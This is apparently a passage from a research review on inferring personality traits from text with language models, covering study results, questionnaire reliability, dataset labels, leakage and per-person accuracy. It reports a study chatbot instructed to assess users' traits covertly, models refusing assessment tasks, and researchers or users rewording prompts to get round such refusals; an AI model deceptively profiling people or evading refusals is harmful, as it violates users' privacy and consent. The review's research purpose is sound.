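For 68 of the users, a Facebook friend had answered ten questions about them. GPT-4's scores correlated with the friends' ratings at .28 on average, and the users' self-reports correlated with those ratings at .30. Peters and Matz conclude that the model is on par with human observers, but the sample is small for that conclusion. With 68 people, the 95% confidence interval around a single correlation of .28 runs from about .04 to .49.

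For conscientiousness, the models agreed with the friends more than either the models or the friends agreed with the users themselves. Language models learn from what people write, including what they write about each other, so they may well have learned some of the same mistaken associations about how a conscientious person sounds.

### When the answer has to be yes or no

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, where nothing they tried gave consistently reliable predictions. They tested GPT-4, which has an estimated trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and four small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion each. The texts were 2,467 student essays, the merged Facebook updates of about 250 people, and 14,221 Reddit posts with a median length of 25 words. For each text, the model had to answer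 1 if a trait was present and 0 if it was absent.

Di Cursi and colleagues ran 135 experiments, one for each combination of model, dataset, trait and prompt. They calculated an F1 score for each of the two answers. For "absent", F1 combines the share of the model's "absent" answers that are right with the share of truly absent cases that it finds. Only 13 experiments reached .5 on both answers. The best result came from a small model, Mistral 7B, which scored about .6 on both for agreeableness in Facebook posts. Trained classifiers had reached roughly the same level before large language models.

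Much of the disagreement with Peters and Matz comes from the yes-or-no format. Suppose a model's scores correlate with a trait at .30, and 50 people in 100 have the trait. If the model labels the 50 highest scorers "present" and the rest "absent", about 60 of the 100 labels are correct, and the F1 score for each label is .60. If it instead labels only the ten lowest scorers "absent", about seven of those ten labels are correct, but it misses 43 of the 50 people without the trait, and its F1 for "absent" falls to .23. The model then fails the test, although its ranking of people has not changed.

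The prompts were likely to make the models set their cut-offs in the wrong place. GPT-4 was told to answer 1 for "high or moderate levels" of a trait, but the Reddit labels counted only high scorers as having it. A model that followed those instructions perfectly would have been marked wrong on every moderate scorer. The basic prompt for the small models asked them to judge the text, not its author, but Di Cursi and colleagues graded the answers against the author's questionnaire. A model could therefore be marked wrong for correctly finding no extraversion in an extravert's post about a broken boiler.

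The small models and very short Reddit posts probably also lowered the results. Still, many people will ask a chatbot whether someone is neurotic, not where they fall on a scale, and these results are a useful warning about that kind of question.

### Text that people produce on request

Facebook updates are found text, which people wrote for their own reasons. Researchers can also elicit text by asking people to talk or write about themselves, and some of the best zero-shot results come from elicited text.

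Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial language models score personality from one group's streams of thought and another group's daily video diaries. They report that the scores' agreement with self-reports matched or exceeded established benchmarks, including how well self-reports agree with ratings by other people. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. Results differed between models, and the average of all the models' scores agreed best with self-reports, presumably because some of the models' errors cancelled out. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2026) examines agreement between models and stability over time in personality scores inferred from social-media activity.

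An experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, gives the clearest evidence of why elicited text helps. They had 566 American adults each send 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then fill in a 60-item questionnaire. The participants did not know the purpose of the study. Chance decided which of three chatbots they got:

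- One had instructions to find out the user's Big Five traits without letting on. Its conversations gave an average correlation of .44 with self-reports.
- One had instructions to get to know the user, as if meeting them for the first time. The average was .22.
- One was an ordinary "helpful assistant" that asked no personal questions. The average was .12.

GPT-4 scored all the transcripts the same way, so the differences must come from the conversations. Users found the chatbot that was secretly assessing them about as natural and pleasant as the one that was just getting to know them. The .12 figure is the best guide to how well a model can infer personality from someone's everyday requests for help.

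Even elicited text can produce poor results. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, trauma survivors and first-year students. The interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words and covered the previous day, difficult experiences and how people had coped. The correlation between GPT-5 mini's zero-shot scores and self-reports was highest for conscientiousness, at .16, and slightly negative for openness, extraversion and neuroticism.

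Earlier studies of such interviews had little better results. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three other models and found a maximum correlation of .27, even though the models gave nearly the same scores on every run. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) reports correlations below .26 throughout, including for two fine-tuned models. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering made hardly any difference.

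### Does fine-tuning help?

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, correlations rose to .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness, but the correlation for openness stayed slightly negative.

Those two figures are suspiciously high. The interviews came from five studies with different questions, so a fine-tuned model could easily learn to tell a firefighter from a student. If the groups also differed in average conscientiousness, the model could do well by predicting each group's average. The results from a simpler model fit this explanation. It reached .58 for conscientiousness when trained on embeddings of only 82 interviews, but did worse (.48) with 414. Park and colleagues needed tens of thousands of people to reach .37. Checking the correlations within each group would show how much of the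 gain is real.

The self-reports also look unusual. They averaged 2.6 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for conscientiousness, while a group of Twitter users who answered the same ten questions averaged about 3.5 and 3.7 after conversion to the same scale. Whatever the cause, a fine-tuned model can learn such peculiarities from its training data, unlike a zero-shot model, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning.

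Fine-tuning probably does improve on zero-shot scoring. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared several scoring methods on a large sample of written answers. Every method showed some validity, but zero-shot scores did worst and fine-tuned models did best.

### Why the results vary so much

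The same model with the same prompt can perform quite differently on different kinds of text. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) gave GPT-4o essays by 2,347 students, who had spent 20 minutes writing down whatever crossed their minds, and tweets by 294 people, usually 100 per person. It did about equally well on all five traits in the essays, but in the tweets it reached .26 for neuroticism and nothing for openness.

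| Study | Text | Model version | Correlations, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Chats steered towards personality | GPT-4, June 2023 | .25 to .64 |
| Peters and Matz | 200 Facebook updates | GPT-4, March 2023 | .26 to .33 |
| Piastra and Catellani | Student essays | GPT-4o, May 2024 | .24 to .28 |
| Piastra and Catellani | Up to 100 tweets | GPT-4o, May 2024 | -.04 to .26 |
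| Peters and colleagues | Chats with an ordinary assistant | GPT-4, June 2023 | .00 to .21 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews about experiences and coping | GPT-5 mini, August 2025 | -.09 to .16 |

The amount of text does not explain this pattern, because the interviews were long and the chats were short. What people talked about seems to matter more. An account of a frightening fire, for example, may reveal little about whether the speaker enjoys art. Chawota and colleagues found that writing prompts aimed at a particular trait gave better scores than generic ones, because the answers contained more information relevant to the trait. Having such information is the first step in Funder's model of accurate judgment.

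Chawota and colleagues also trained models to predict how people rated the written answers, and the predictions correlated with those ratings at .83 on average. Software can evidently learn to rate an answer much as people do. What someone writes is more weakly related to how they describe themselves on a questionnaire.

Short questionnaires account for some of the spread. The Twitter users and the interviewees had answered only two questions per trait. In the interview study, the reliability of those scores, judged by how well the two answers agreed, ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. A reliability of .43 shrinks a correlation that would be .30 against a perfect questionnaire to about .20, but it cannot reduce a good estimate's correlation to zero.

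It is also unclear whether newer models do better. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, essays from the same collection that Piastra and Catellani had used. The model's high-or-low answers correlated with high-or-low labels at .17 on average. Splitting scores in two weakens correlations. If both sets of scores were bell-shaped and split at the middle, .17 would correspond to about .26 on continuous scales, close to the .27 that GPT-4o had averaged two years earlier. But both newer models here are small, cheap versions, and none of these studies gave the largest models of 2026 a person's full history of posts.

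### Flattery, false confidence and refusals

*Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on four letters from each of 155 Czech speakers: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. The model tended to rate the writers favourably, as outgoing, kind, organised, calm and open-minded. Depending on the prompt, it recognised introversion in 0 to 13 of the 168 letters by people who described themselves as introverted, and high neuroticism in 11 to 62 of the 200 letters by people who scored high on that trait.

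In a study by Derner and colleagues, ChatGPT's personality scores correlated weakly with writers' self-reports, as did those of two people who read the same letters. ChatGPT's scores were mostly closer to the self-reports than the two readers' scores were. But on extraversion, scored from 0 to 4, its typical error was at least 1.26 points, compared with 1.03 if every writer had been given the sample's average score. ChatGPT's scores varied little from writer to writer, which avoids some large errors but does not help to tell people apart.

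Language models do not always rate people more favourably than people rate themselves. GPT-4 rated Facebook users less favourably than they rated themselves on three traits. GPT-4o gave the student essayists an average of about 4.5 out of 5 for neuroticism, compared with 3.0 from their own answers. The kind of text probably plays a part, since few job applicants admit that they are disorganised, but a student who writes down every passing thought for 20 minutes is likely to mention a worry.

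When Di Cursi and colleagues added detailed trait descriptions to the prompt, they found a different bias, towards answering that a trait is present, whether or not it is desirable. Their template listed behaviours that should count as "present" but gave only adjectives for "absent", which may have skewed the answers.

Asking a model to rate its confidence does not solve these problems. When Piastra and Catellani had GPT-4o do this on a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings averaged .79 for openness in tweets, even though its openness scores had no relation to the self-reports. In the essays, its confidence ratings were higher for higher trait scores, but those scores were, if anything, less accurate. As the researchers reduced the number of tweets, the correlations fell towards zero while the confidence ratings stayed fairly high.

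Sometimes a model gives no usable score. GPT-4 returned no score for about 5% of Reddit posts and 1% of essays, and the failures that Di Cursi and colleagues inspected came from its safety filters. Phi-3, the smallest model they tested, failed on more than 80% of the essays because it refused, rambled or misunderstood the task. A more detailed prompt eliminated the problem. Many models also refuse tasks that sound like psychological assessment, so the researchers reduced refusals by wording their basic prompt as a question about the text.

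### Which words the models rely on

A language model's scores are even harder to trace than those of a trained model, because users of commercial systems cannot inspect the network. Harbison and Goel's method, LEX-EC, needs only the model's answers. They ask a model to label a text high or low on each trait, then hide most of the words that carry the text's subject matter and ask again. They keep grammatical words, punctuation, and vocabulary about emotion and thinking, so "I am so worried about my chemistry exam on Friday" would become something like "I am so worried about my _ on _". If the second set of labels is as good as the first, the remaining words must have been enough for the model to label the text.

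On the full essay collection, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation barely changed for agreeableness, from .151 to .150, and fell slightly for openness, from .168 to .158. For conscientiousness, it dropped from .220 to .121. Apparently, the model can estimate agreeableness from tone and emotional vocabulary, while its estimates of conscientiousness depend more on what people write about. The test shows that these words are sufficient, but it cannot show that the model uses them when it has the whole text.

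In course introductions by 226 graduate students, only extraversion was detected fairly consistently. It was detected in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt, and in two of ten after masking. These posts were private, so they cannot have been in the models' training data. Nobody outside the companies that built the models knows whether the public essays and Facebook posts were.

Harbison and Goel also tried single Facebook statuses, averaging 17 words, from 164 people. Across five models, two prompts and five traits, 4 of 50 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. None of the four came from GPT-5.4-mini. A single status update is therefore close to useless for scoring personality, although Peters and Matz's results show that 20 can carry a signal.

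The models' explanations are a poor guide to what they rely on. Harbison and Goel asked GPT-4o-mini to explain its extraversion labels, first without specific guidance and then with instructions to focus on language and emotion. The share of purely linguistic explanations rose from 50% to 68%, but both linguistic and other explanations accompanied correct and incorrect labels. In the first round, the model cited sport or fitness 14 times when it correctly labelled someone an extravert and 14 times when it did so incorrectly.

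### What changed in practice

Few organisations ever had the data and skills to build a trained model. Peters and Matz needed only a few sentences of instructions and 30 requests per person, and they say this democratises psychological assessment. They also warn that the method makes it much easier to profile people without their knowledge, and suggest that providers might need to stop users from profiling thousands or millions of people.

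Such safeguards would be hard to enforce, since users can get round a refusal by rewording the request. The small models that Di Cursi and colleagues tested also run on a user's own computer. This lets people analyse their own posts in private, but no provider can see or block them if they analyse someone else's.

Checking the scores still requires people who have answered a questionnaire, and the results for one kind of text do not carry over to another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* that language models can assist with psychological measurement under controlled conditions but cannot yet replace validated tests when the stakes are high. A landlord who pastes an applicant's last three tweets into a chatbot is not working under controlled conditions, but the chatbot will probably still return a score for each of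 the five traits.

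## What are the inferred scores checked against?

Researchers usually check inferred scores against self-reports. If a model rates someone as untidy but that person's own answers describe a tidy person, researchers count the model as wrong. Bleidorn and Hopwood point out that these studies have "implicitly accepted" Big Five questionnaires as the truth about personality. Questionnaires are convenient because they are cheap and psychologists know a lot about them, but the answers contain errors, and researchers have often added more when turning the answers into labels for a dataset.

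### How well do people know themselves?

Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict everyday behaviours such as arguing, singing and watching TV. For all 25 behaviours except laughing, the residents thought people could predict their own behaviour better than that of others they knew well. Psychologists seem to share this view, since 70% of the personality assessment studies that one specialist journal published in 2003 used only self-reports.

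Vazire and Mehl had 79 students carry a sound recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and research assistants noted what each student was doing. The students also rated how much they did each of 20 things compared with the average person, and up to three friends, relatives or partners rated them too. Self-ratings correlated with the recorded behaviour at .26 on average, and so did the combined ratings from people who knew them. A single friend's ratings did almost as well, at .23. Four days of short recordings are a noisy record of how someone usually behaves, but the noise lowers the correlations for both self-ratings and ratings by others.

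Some earlier studies of everyday behaviour found self-ratings more accurate, but they measured the behaviour by asking the same people to report it, which favours self-ratings. Comparisons between software and friends have a similar bias. Park and colleagues' model agreed with self-reports slightly better than Facebook friends did, but the researchers had trained it to match self-reports, whereas the friends were giving their opinions. Bleidorn and Hopwood make the same objection to a similar study, in which a model based on Facebook likes outperformed friends.

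Who judges better also depends on the trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism, and that others would judge them more accurately on traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intellect. The study had 165 participants, each rated by four friends and up to four strangers. According to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), participants took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a two-minute speech to stern experimenters about what they liked and disliked about their bodies.

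In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire reports that self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety, which coders judged from signs such as nervous hand movements. Neither was better for talkativeness, and friends' ratings were better for intelligence and creativity. Friends were too generous overall, but the people they praised most tended to score highest.

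Self-reports appear to be a fairly good criterion for neuroticism and a poorer one for openness, which includes creativity and intellect. Openness is also the trait that Park and colleagues' model predicted best, but the model may partly be predicting how creative people think they are.

Self-presentation, the effort to make a good impression, can distort both questionnaire answers and social-media posts. If someone who wants to seem cheerful posts cheerful updates and agrees with cheerful questionnaire items, a model that predicts the answers from the posts will look accurate whether or not the person is happy. But people don't always flatter themselves. Vazire and Mehl note that people also like to confirm what they already believe about themselves, so someone who has always felt shy may keep claiming to be shy long after it has stopped being true.

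Self-ratings also depend on whom people compare themselves with. A man from a quiet farming family may agree that he "is talkative", while a much more talkative woman who works in radio may not. Psychologists call this the *reference-group effect*.

### Correcting for noise

Questionnaire scores also contain random error, for instance from misread questions and passing moods. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how such error lowers, or *attenuates*, a correlation:

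observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

The true r is the correlation that two error-free measures would have. Suppose it is .50 and the inferred scores have a reliability of .70, which is about what Park and colleagues found between neighbouring six-month periods.

| Questionnaire | Reliability | Calculation | Observed r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | .85 | .50 × √(.85 × .70) | .39 |
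| Two questions per trait | .35 | .50 × √(.35 × .70) | .25 |

The software is the same in both rows, but a team that used the short questionnaire would report a much weaker result.

Researchers can also run the formula backwards, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This turns both results into .50. If one team publishes its raw .39 and another its corrected .50, the second team's software looks better although it is identical. Raw and corrected correlations should therefore never be compared directly. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev reviewed 220 studies for the Moscow company Humanteq in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) and found both kinds of figure, as well as studies that did not specify which they used. The supplement to *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* lists raw and corrected figures together,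 so readers can choose the right one for a comparison.

Which error to correct for depends on the question. Correcting only for the questionnaire's unreliability gives .42 in both rows, which is the correlation between the software's actual scores and an error-free measure of the trait. The .50 applies to hypothetical software that makes no random errors.

The corrected figure also depends on how researchers measure reliability. Answers to a question about talkativeness and one about energy may agree poorly, even though people answer both much the same way a month later. If researchers use the agreement between the questions (.35), the observed .25 becomes .50. If they use a stability over time of .70, it becomes only .35. Neither correction removes errors that the posts and the questionnaire share, such as those from self-presentation.

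### How three datasets got their labels

Many studies reuse the same few datasets, whose labels came about in very different ways.

**Essays** is a collection of about 2,500 stream-of-consciousness essays by students. The students also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, but the version of the dataset that many researchers use records only whether each student was high or low on each trait. Researchers usually cite Pennebaker and King's 1999 paper as the source. Novikov and colleagues suspect that the dataset grew out of a later project, because its essays date from 1997 to 2004 and Pennebaker and King had finished collecting theirs in 1998. In both projects, each student wrote at least two essays, so a random split can put the same student in both the training set and the test set.

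**myPersonality** drew on Facebook users who took a personality test through its application, about 30% of whom agreed to share their profile data. It therefore leaves out people who avoided Facebook, had no interest in personality tests or preferred not to share. Only a small subset, released by the organisers of a 2013 workshop, remains public. It contains about 10,000 posts by 250 people, with both numerical scores and high-or-low labels. The studies in Novikov and colleagues' review reused this dataset more often than any other.

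Many of those 250 people wrote very little. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 125 with at least 25 posts. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .30 runs from about .13 to .45, so small differences between models mean little.

The 125 users also described themselves as very open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so a model can look accurate by giving everyone a high score. When Di Cursi and colleagues had language models answer a questionnaire as each user would, two small models that saw no posts missed the users' openness scores by only .47 points on average. GPT-4, which saw the posts, missed by .50. Presumably the small models' default answers were already close to this group's high scores.

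**PANDORA** required much more guesswork. Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020), in *PANDORA Talks*, took the scores from comments in which Reddit users reported their results on online tests:

1. They searched for comments that mentioned agreeableness, openness and extraversion, the three trait names that users were most likely to spell correctly.
2. They looked for a link to the test in the post that the user was replying to. They discarded results from services that estimate personality from text, because a model trained on those would be learning to copy another model.
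3. They used software to extract the scores and checked every comment by hand. The software was right about 80% of the time, and they extracted the rest themselves. This produced scores for about 1,000 users from 12 different tests.
4. For comments with no link, they trained a classifier to guess the test from the wording. This added 600 users, for a total of 1,608.
5. They put all the scores on a percentile scale from 0 to 100. Verbal results such as "average" became numbers in steps of ten.

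A wrong guess in step 4 can make a label badly wrong, because a 70 may be a raw score on one test and a percentile on another. Even true percentiles are not all comparable, because some tests compare people with everyone who took the test online, and others with a particular group, such as students, often of the same age and gender. The labels therefore contain errors beyond those of any one questionnaire, and no single reliability figure can correct for them.

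The Reddit users in PANDORA chose both to take a personality test and to publish the result. On average, they scored at about the 63rd percentile for openness and the 37th for extraversion. Gjurković and colleagues warn that this group may not represent Reddit users as a whole and certainly does not represent the general population.

### The cost of cutting a trait in two

Of the 218 studies in Novikov and colleagues' review that built a model, 96 reported accuracy, usually the share of people the model put in the right category. To measure accuracy this way, researchers have to split a continuous trait into categories, usually high and low. If they split it at the median, someone at the 51st percentile gets the same label as someone at the 99th and the opposite label from someone at the 49th.

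Many of these labels would change if people took the questionnaire again. If scores from the two occasions correlated at .85 and followed a bell curve, about 18 in 100 people would get a different label. At .35, about 39 would, compared with 50 if the labels were assigned by coin toss. No model can reliably predict labels that are this unstable.

Researchers also group people's scores differently. Some split them at the average, some at the median, and some make three groups. Others leave out everyone in the middle and test only people with extreme scores, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. At a correlation of .30, for example, testing only the top and bottom quarters raises the share of correct labels from about 60% to about 65%.

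### When the text gives away the label

*Leakage* occurs when a model gets information about the right answers that it would not have in real use. *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of Barcelona fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on posts from an online personality forum whose members had stated their Myers-Briggs types. The models seemed accurate, but members often named their own types in their posts, such as "INTJ" or "ENFP". When the researchers masked these names, performance dropped sharply, and the remaining words that most influenced the predictions often had nothing to do with personality theory.

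On the Essays dataset, the same kinds of model were only moderately accurate, but the influential words made more sense. "Sorority" and "fun" raised the predicted extraversion score. "Hate" raised the agreeableness score, which puzzled the researchers until they saw that students had used it to say they hated costing their parents money.

PANDORA carries a similar risk, because the comment in which someone reports their openness score is also the source of the label. Anyone who trains a model on that person's comments has to remove that comment first.

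Leakage can also come from careless data preparation. Only 44 of the 218 studies explicitly reported using separate data for training, tuning and final testing. Among the studies that Novikov and colleagues could compare, correlations with self-reports mostly stayed below .4 to .5. Two studies had far higher correlations, with one exceeding .6 for all five traits and the other reaching about .75 for neuroticism. Both had transformed their data before training the model, and neither made clear whether the transformation used the test data.

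### Agreement is only one kind of evidence

Even with perfect labels, a study would show only that software can predict questionnaire scores. Finding out what a test measures is a broader task, which psychologists call *construct validation*. Bleidorn and Hopwood explain why this matters using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a psychiatric questionnaire from 1943. Its developers chose questions purely because people with different diagnoses answered them differently. The test distinguished the groups well, but some questions had no clear connection to the relevant disorder, and many counted towards several scales. Psychologists came to refer to the scales by number instead of by name.

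Training selects a model's words and likes in much the same way. Early studies of digital records found, for example, that neuroticism correlated at .18 with the length of a person's surname. Bleidorn and Hopwood think such a result is unlikely to recur in another sample, and recommend that experts check whether a model's strongest signals fit the trait. In one study that Novikov and colleagues describe, two personality researchers picked out the passages they thought revealed most about the writers. Their choices matched the model's for openness and agreeableness, but agreement was no better than chance for the other three traits.

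Tay, Woo and colleagues (2020) also ask, in *Psychometric and Validity Issues in Machine Learning Approaches to Personality Assessment*, how personality causes differences in the scores. If extraverts write "party" because they go to more parties, the word should help predict extraversion on other platforms too. It may not if it works only because the outgoing people in one sample happened to be students. In the European Journal of Personality's *Interview with authors of the Special Issue on Behavioral Assessment* (2020), Woo and Tay say that social-media text predicts personality with some accuracy but that many questions remain unanswered.

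Few studies have tested whether inferred scores predict what people do, which is separate evidence from agreement with their questionnaires. Novikov and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed checked only agreement with the criterion. None tested whether inferred scores could improve predictions made from other measures. The only study that ran conventional tests of both reliability over time and links with outside measures used recordings of brain activity, not text.

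Self-reports are sometimes a better criterion than behaviour. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents and had them predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires about online experiences, sleep and social support. The models did better on experiences that were visible in the messages, such as discrimination, than on whether the adolescents felt supported. They often treated a supportive message as evidence that the recipient felt supported, even when the recipient's answers indicated otherwise. Only the adolescents could say how they felt, and much of neuroticism also consists of feelings that only the person can report.

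### What inferred scores might add

Questionnaires have errors, so an inferred score that disagrees with a questionnaire is not necessarily wrong. Suppose a man believes he is punctual but posts every week about missing trains. A model trained on thousands of other people may give him a low score for conscientiousness. That score could be closer to the truth than his questionnaire answers, but researchers would still count it as an error.

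Researchers can test the *incremental validity* of inferred scores by predicting a behaviour from self-reports, then adding the inferred scores to see whether the prediction improves. In Vazire and Mehl's averages, for example, self-ratings and other people's ratings each correlated with behaviour at .26, and they correlated with each other at .38. If a single behaviour had exactly these values, the best combination of the two ratings would correlate with it at .31.

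To pass this test, an inferred score must add information about the behaviour to what the questionnaire already provides. If the score correlates with self-reports at .38, and self-reports correlate with the behaviour at .26, the score will correlate with the behaviour at about .10 (.26 × .38) even if it contains nothing that the self-report lacks. It would improve the prediction only if its correlation with the behaviour were higher than that.

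Some results suggest that inferred scores add information beyond self-reports. Bleidorn and Hopwood describe a study in which scores based on Facebook likes predicted the size of people's social networks better than self-reports did. But likes and friend counts both reflect how much people use Facebook, which weakens this evidence.

A later study found that romantic partners' personality scores were more alike when inferred from their likes and language (correlations of .20 to .47) than when self-reported (below .15). The researchers attributed the difference to a reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against those around them. A man who is tidier than most people but less tidy than his wife may call himself untidy, whereas software does not compare him with her.

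But couples also visit the same places, enjoy the same bands and pick up each other's jokes, so their inferred scores could be similar even if their personalities were not. Bleidorn and Hopwood warn that such scores may partly measure interests instead of traits. Recording how both partners behave when they are apart, as Vazire and Mehl did with students, would help show which explanation is right.

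## How accurate is a score for one person?

Inferred scores usually correlate with self-reports at .3 to .4. That is enough to learn something about thousands of people at once, but it removes very little of the uncertainty about any one of them. Someone whose posts put them well above average on a trait may easily be below average in their self-report.

### What the pooled studies found

The meta-analysis *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018), which combined the results of many studies, found average correlations from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. A companion review, *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media* (Settanni, Azucar and Marengo), put the average across all traits at .34. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*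 (Marengo and Montag, 2020) covered only Facebook and also found .34, although its online abstract gives .33.

These averages all mix posts with Likes, pictures, counts of friends or updates, and personal details such as age and gender, so none is for text alone. This matters because Marengo and Montag found correlations about .24 higher in studies that combined several kinds of data, and also in studies that used personal details.

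Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (*Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?*, 2021) pooled 23 studies of text alone and found lower average correlations, from .26 to .30. They included simple indicators such as word counts as well as trained models, so these averages are probably too low for a good model. They cite four studies that trained a predictive model on text. Three, including Park and colleagues' Facebook study, average .32 to .39 depending on the trait. The fourth, with 376 people, reported correlations of .58 to .78, which are hard to believe.

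*Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024), the largest of these reviews, covers 534 results from 42 studies, some of which used videos or smartphone data. The average result is .30.

| Meta-analysis | Data | Average correlation | Corrected for unreliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azucar and colleagues | Mixed social-media data | .29 to .40 | Apparently not |
| Settanni and colleagues | Mixed social-media data | .34 | No correction described |
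| Marengo and Montag | Mixed Facebook data | .28 to .39 | No correction described |
| Moreno and colleagues | Text alone | .26 to .30 | No correction described |
| Hinds and Joinson | Mixed, including video and smartphones | .30 | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because Hinds and Joinson write their result as ρ (rho). Some researchers use that symbol only for correlations corrected for unreliability, and others use it for any estimate of the correlation in a population. If their figure is corrected, the raw average is below .30.

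The reviews share much of their data, so their similar averages are weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. Of the 23 studies in Marengo and Montag's analysis, 17 used myPersonality, and 16 came from the literature Azucar and colleagues had already selected. Individual studies also differ far more than the averages do. Nearly 90% of the variation in Marengo and Montag's results came from differences between studies. For some traits, Moreno and colleagues found averages about twice as high in conference papers as in journal articles, which may reflect looser testing.

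Novikov and colleagues put the credible upper limit at .42 to .48, depending on the trait, based on the minority of studies that reported separate test data. They were surprised that, in Marengo and Montag's analysis, the six studies without a separate test set did no better than the rest. Three of those six tested a ready-made commercial service that the researcher had not fitted to the users in question, so there was no training data to keep separate. This may explain the result.

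### What a correlation of .38 means for one person

Park and colleagues' average of .38 is a fair figure for a good model with plenty of text. The calculations below are in standard deviations and assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

Squaring the correlation of .38 gives .144, so the inferred scores account for about 14% of the variance in self-reports and leave about 86% unexplained. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

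The typical size of the remaining error is the square root of .856, or .925 standard deviations. Without any information about a person, the best guess is the average, and 95% of people are within 1.96 standard deviations of it. With the inferred score, the 95% range is 1.96 × .925, or about 1.81 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Reading 4,000 words of someone's posts therefore narrows the range by less than 8%.

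If a woman's inferred conscientiousness is one standard deviation above average, the best prediction of her self-report is .38 standard deviations above average. The 95% range runs from 1.43 standard deviations below average to 2.19 above, or from the 8th to the 99th percentile. There is a 34% chance that her self-report is below average.

**Comparing two people.** Take two people at random and ask which is more conscientious. The software gets the order right when the difference between their inferred scores has the same sign as the difference between their self-reports. Those two differences also correlate at .38, and for bell-shaped scores the chance that their signs match is

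½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The arcsine of .38 is .390 radians. Dividing by π gives .124, and adding .5 gives .624, so the software is right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Judged by their self-reports, about 42% of the people whom the software puts in the top quarter belong there, and another 11% belong in the bottom quarter. The chance of belonging rises with the inferred score. The top quarter starts .674 standard deviations above average. Someone whose inferred score is exactly at that cut-off has a predicted self-report of only .38 × .674, or .256. To qualify, their actual self-report must be at least .418 higher than predicted, which is .45 of the typical error, and the chance of that is 33%. For someone whose inferred score is two standard deviations above average, the chance of qualifying is 54%.

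The next table repeats these calculations for other correlations.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Variance explained | 95% range, either way | Pairs in the right order | Top-quarter picks that belong there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No information | 0% | 1.96 | 50% | 25% |
| .30 | Hinds and Joinson's average | 9% | 1.87 | 60% | 38% |
| .38 | Park and colleagues' model | 14% | 1.81 | 62% | 42% |
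| .48 | Novikov and colleagues' highest credible figure | 23% | 1.72 | 66% | 47% |
| .75 | Two Big Five questionnaires | 56% | 1.30 | 77% | 64% |

*The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, estimates that digital footprints can predict about 5% of the variance in personality traits. That corresponds to a correlation of about .22, which is lower than in any row of the table where the score carries some information.

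These calculations treat the questionnaire as error-free, but allowing for its measurement error changes the results little. If its reliability is .85, the correlation with an error-free measure of the trait would be about .41, and the software would put just under 64% of pairs in the right order.

According to Novikov and colleagues, Big Five questionnaires usually correlate with one another at .6 to .9. Moreno and colleagues conclude that text is "not too far" behind questionnaires, citing a review by Pace and Brannick in which different scales meant to measure the same trait mostly correlated below .50. But that review covered questionnaires from different traditions, which often define the traits differently. An employer who used an applicant's posts instead of a questionnaire would lose a lot of accuracy.

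### A commercial service put to the test

Anyone who buys a score for one person needs the score itself to be accurate, not just the person's rank relative to others. Golbeck (2016), in *Predicting Personality from Social Media Text*, ran posts by nearly 9,000 users from four datasets through Receptiviti, a commercial service built on LIWC, and compared its scores with the users' personality scores. The average error was between 15% and 30%, worse than for other published methods.

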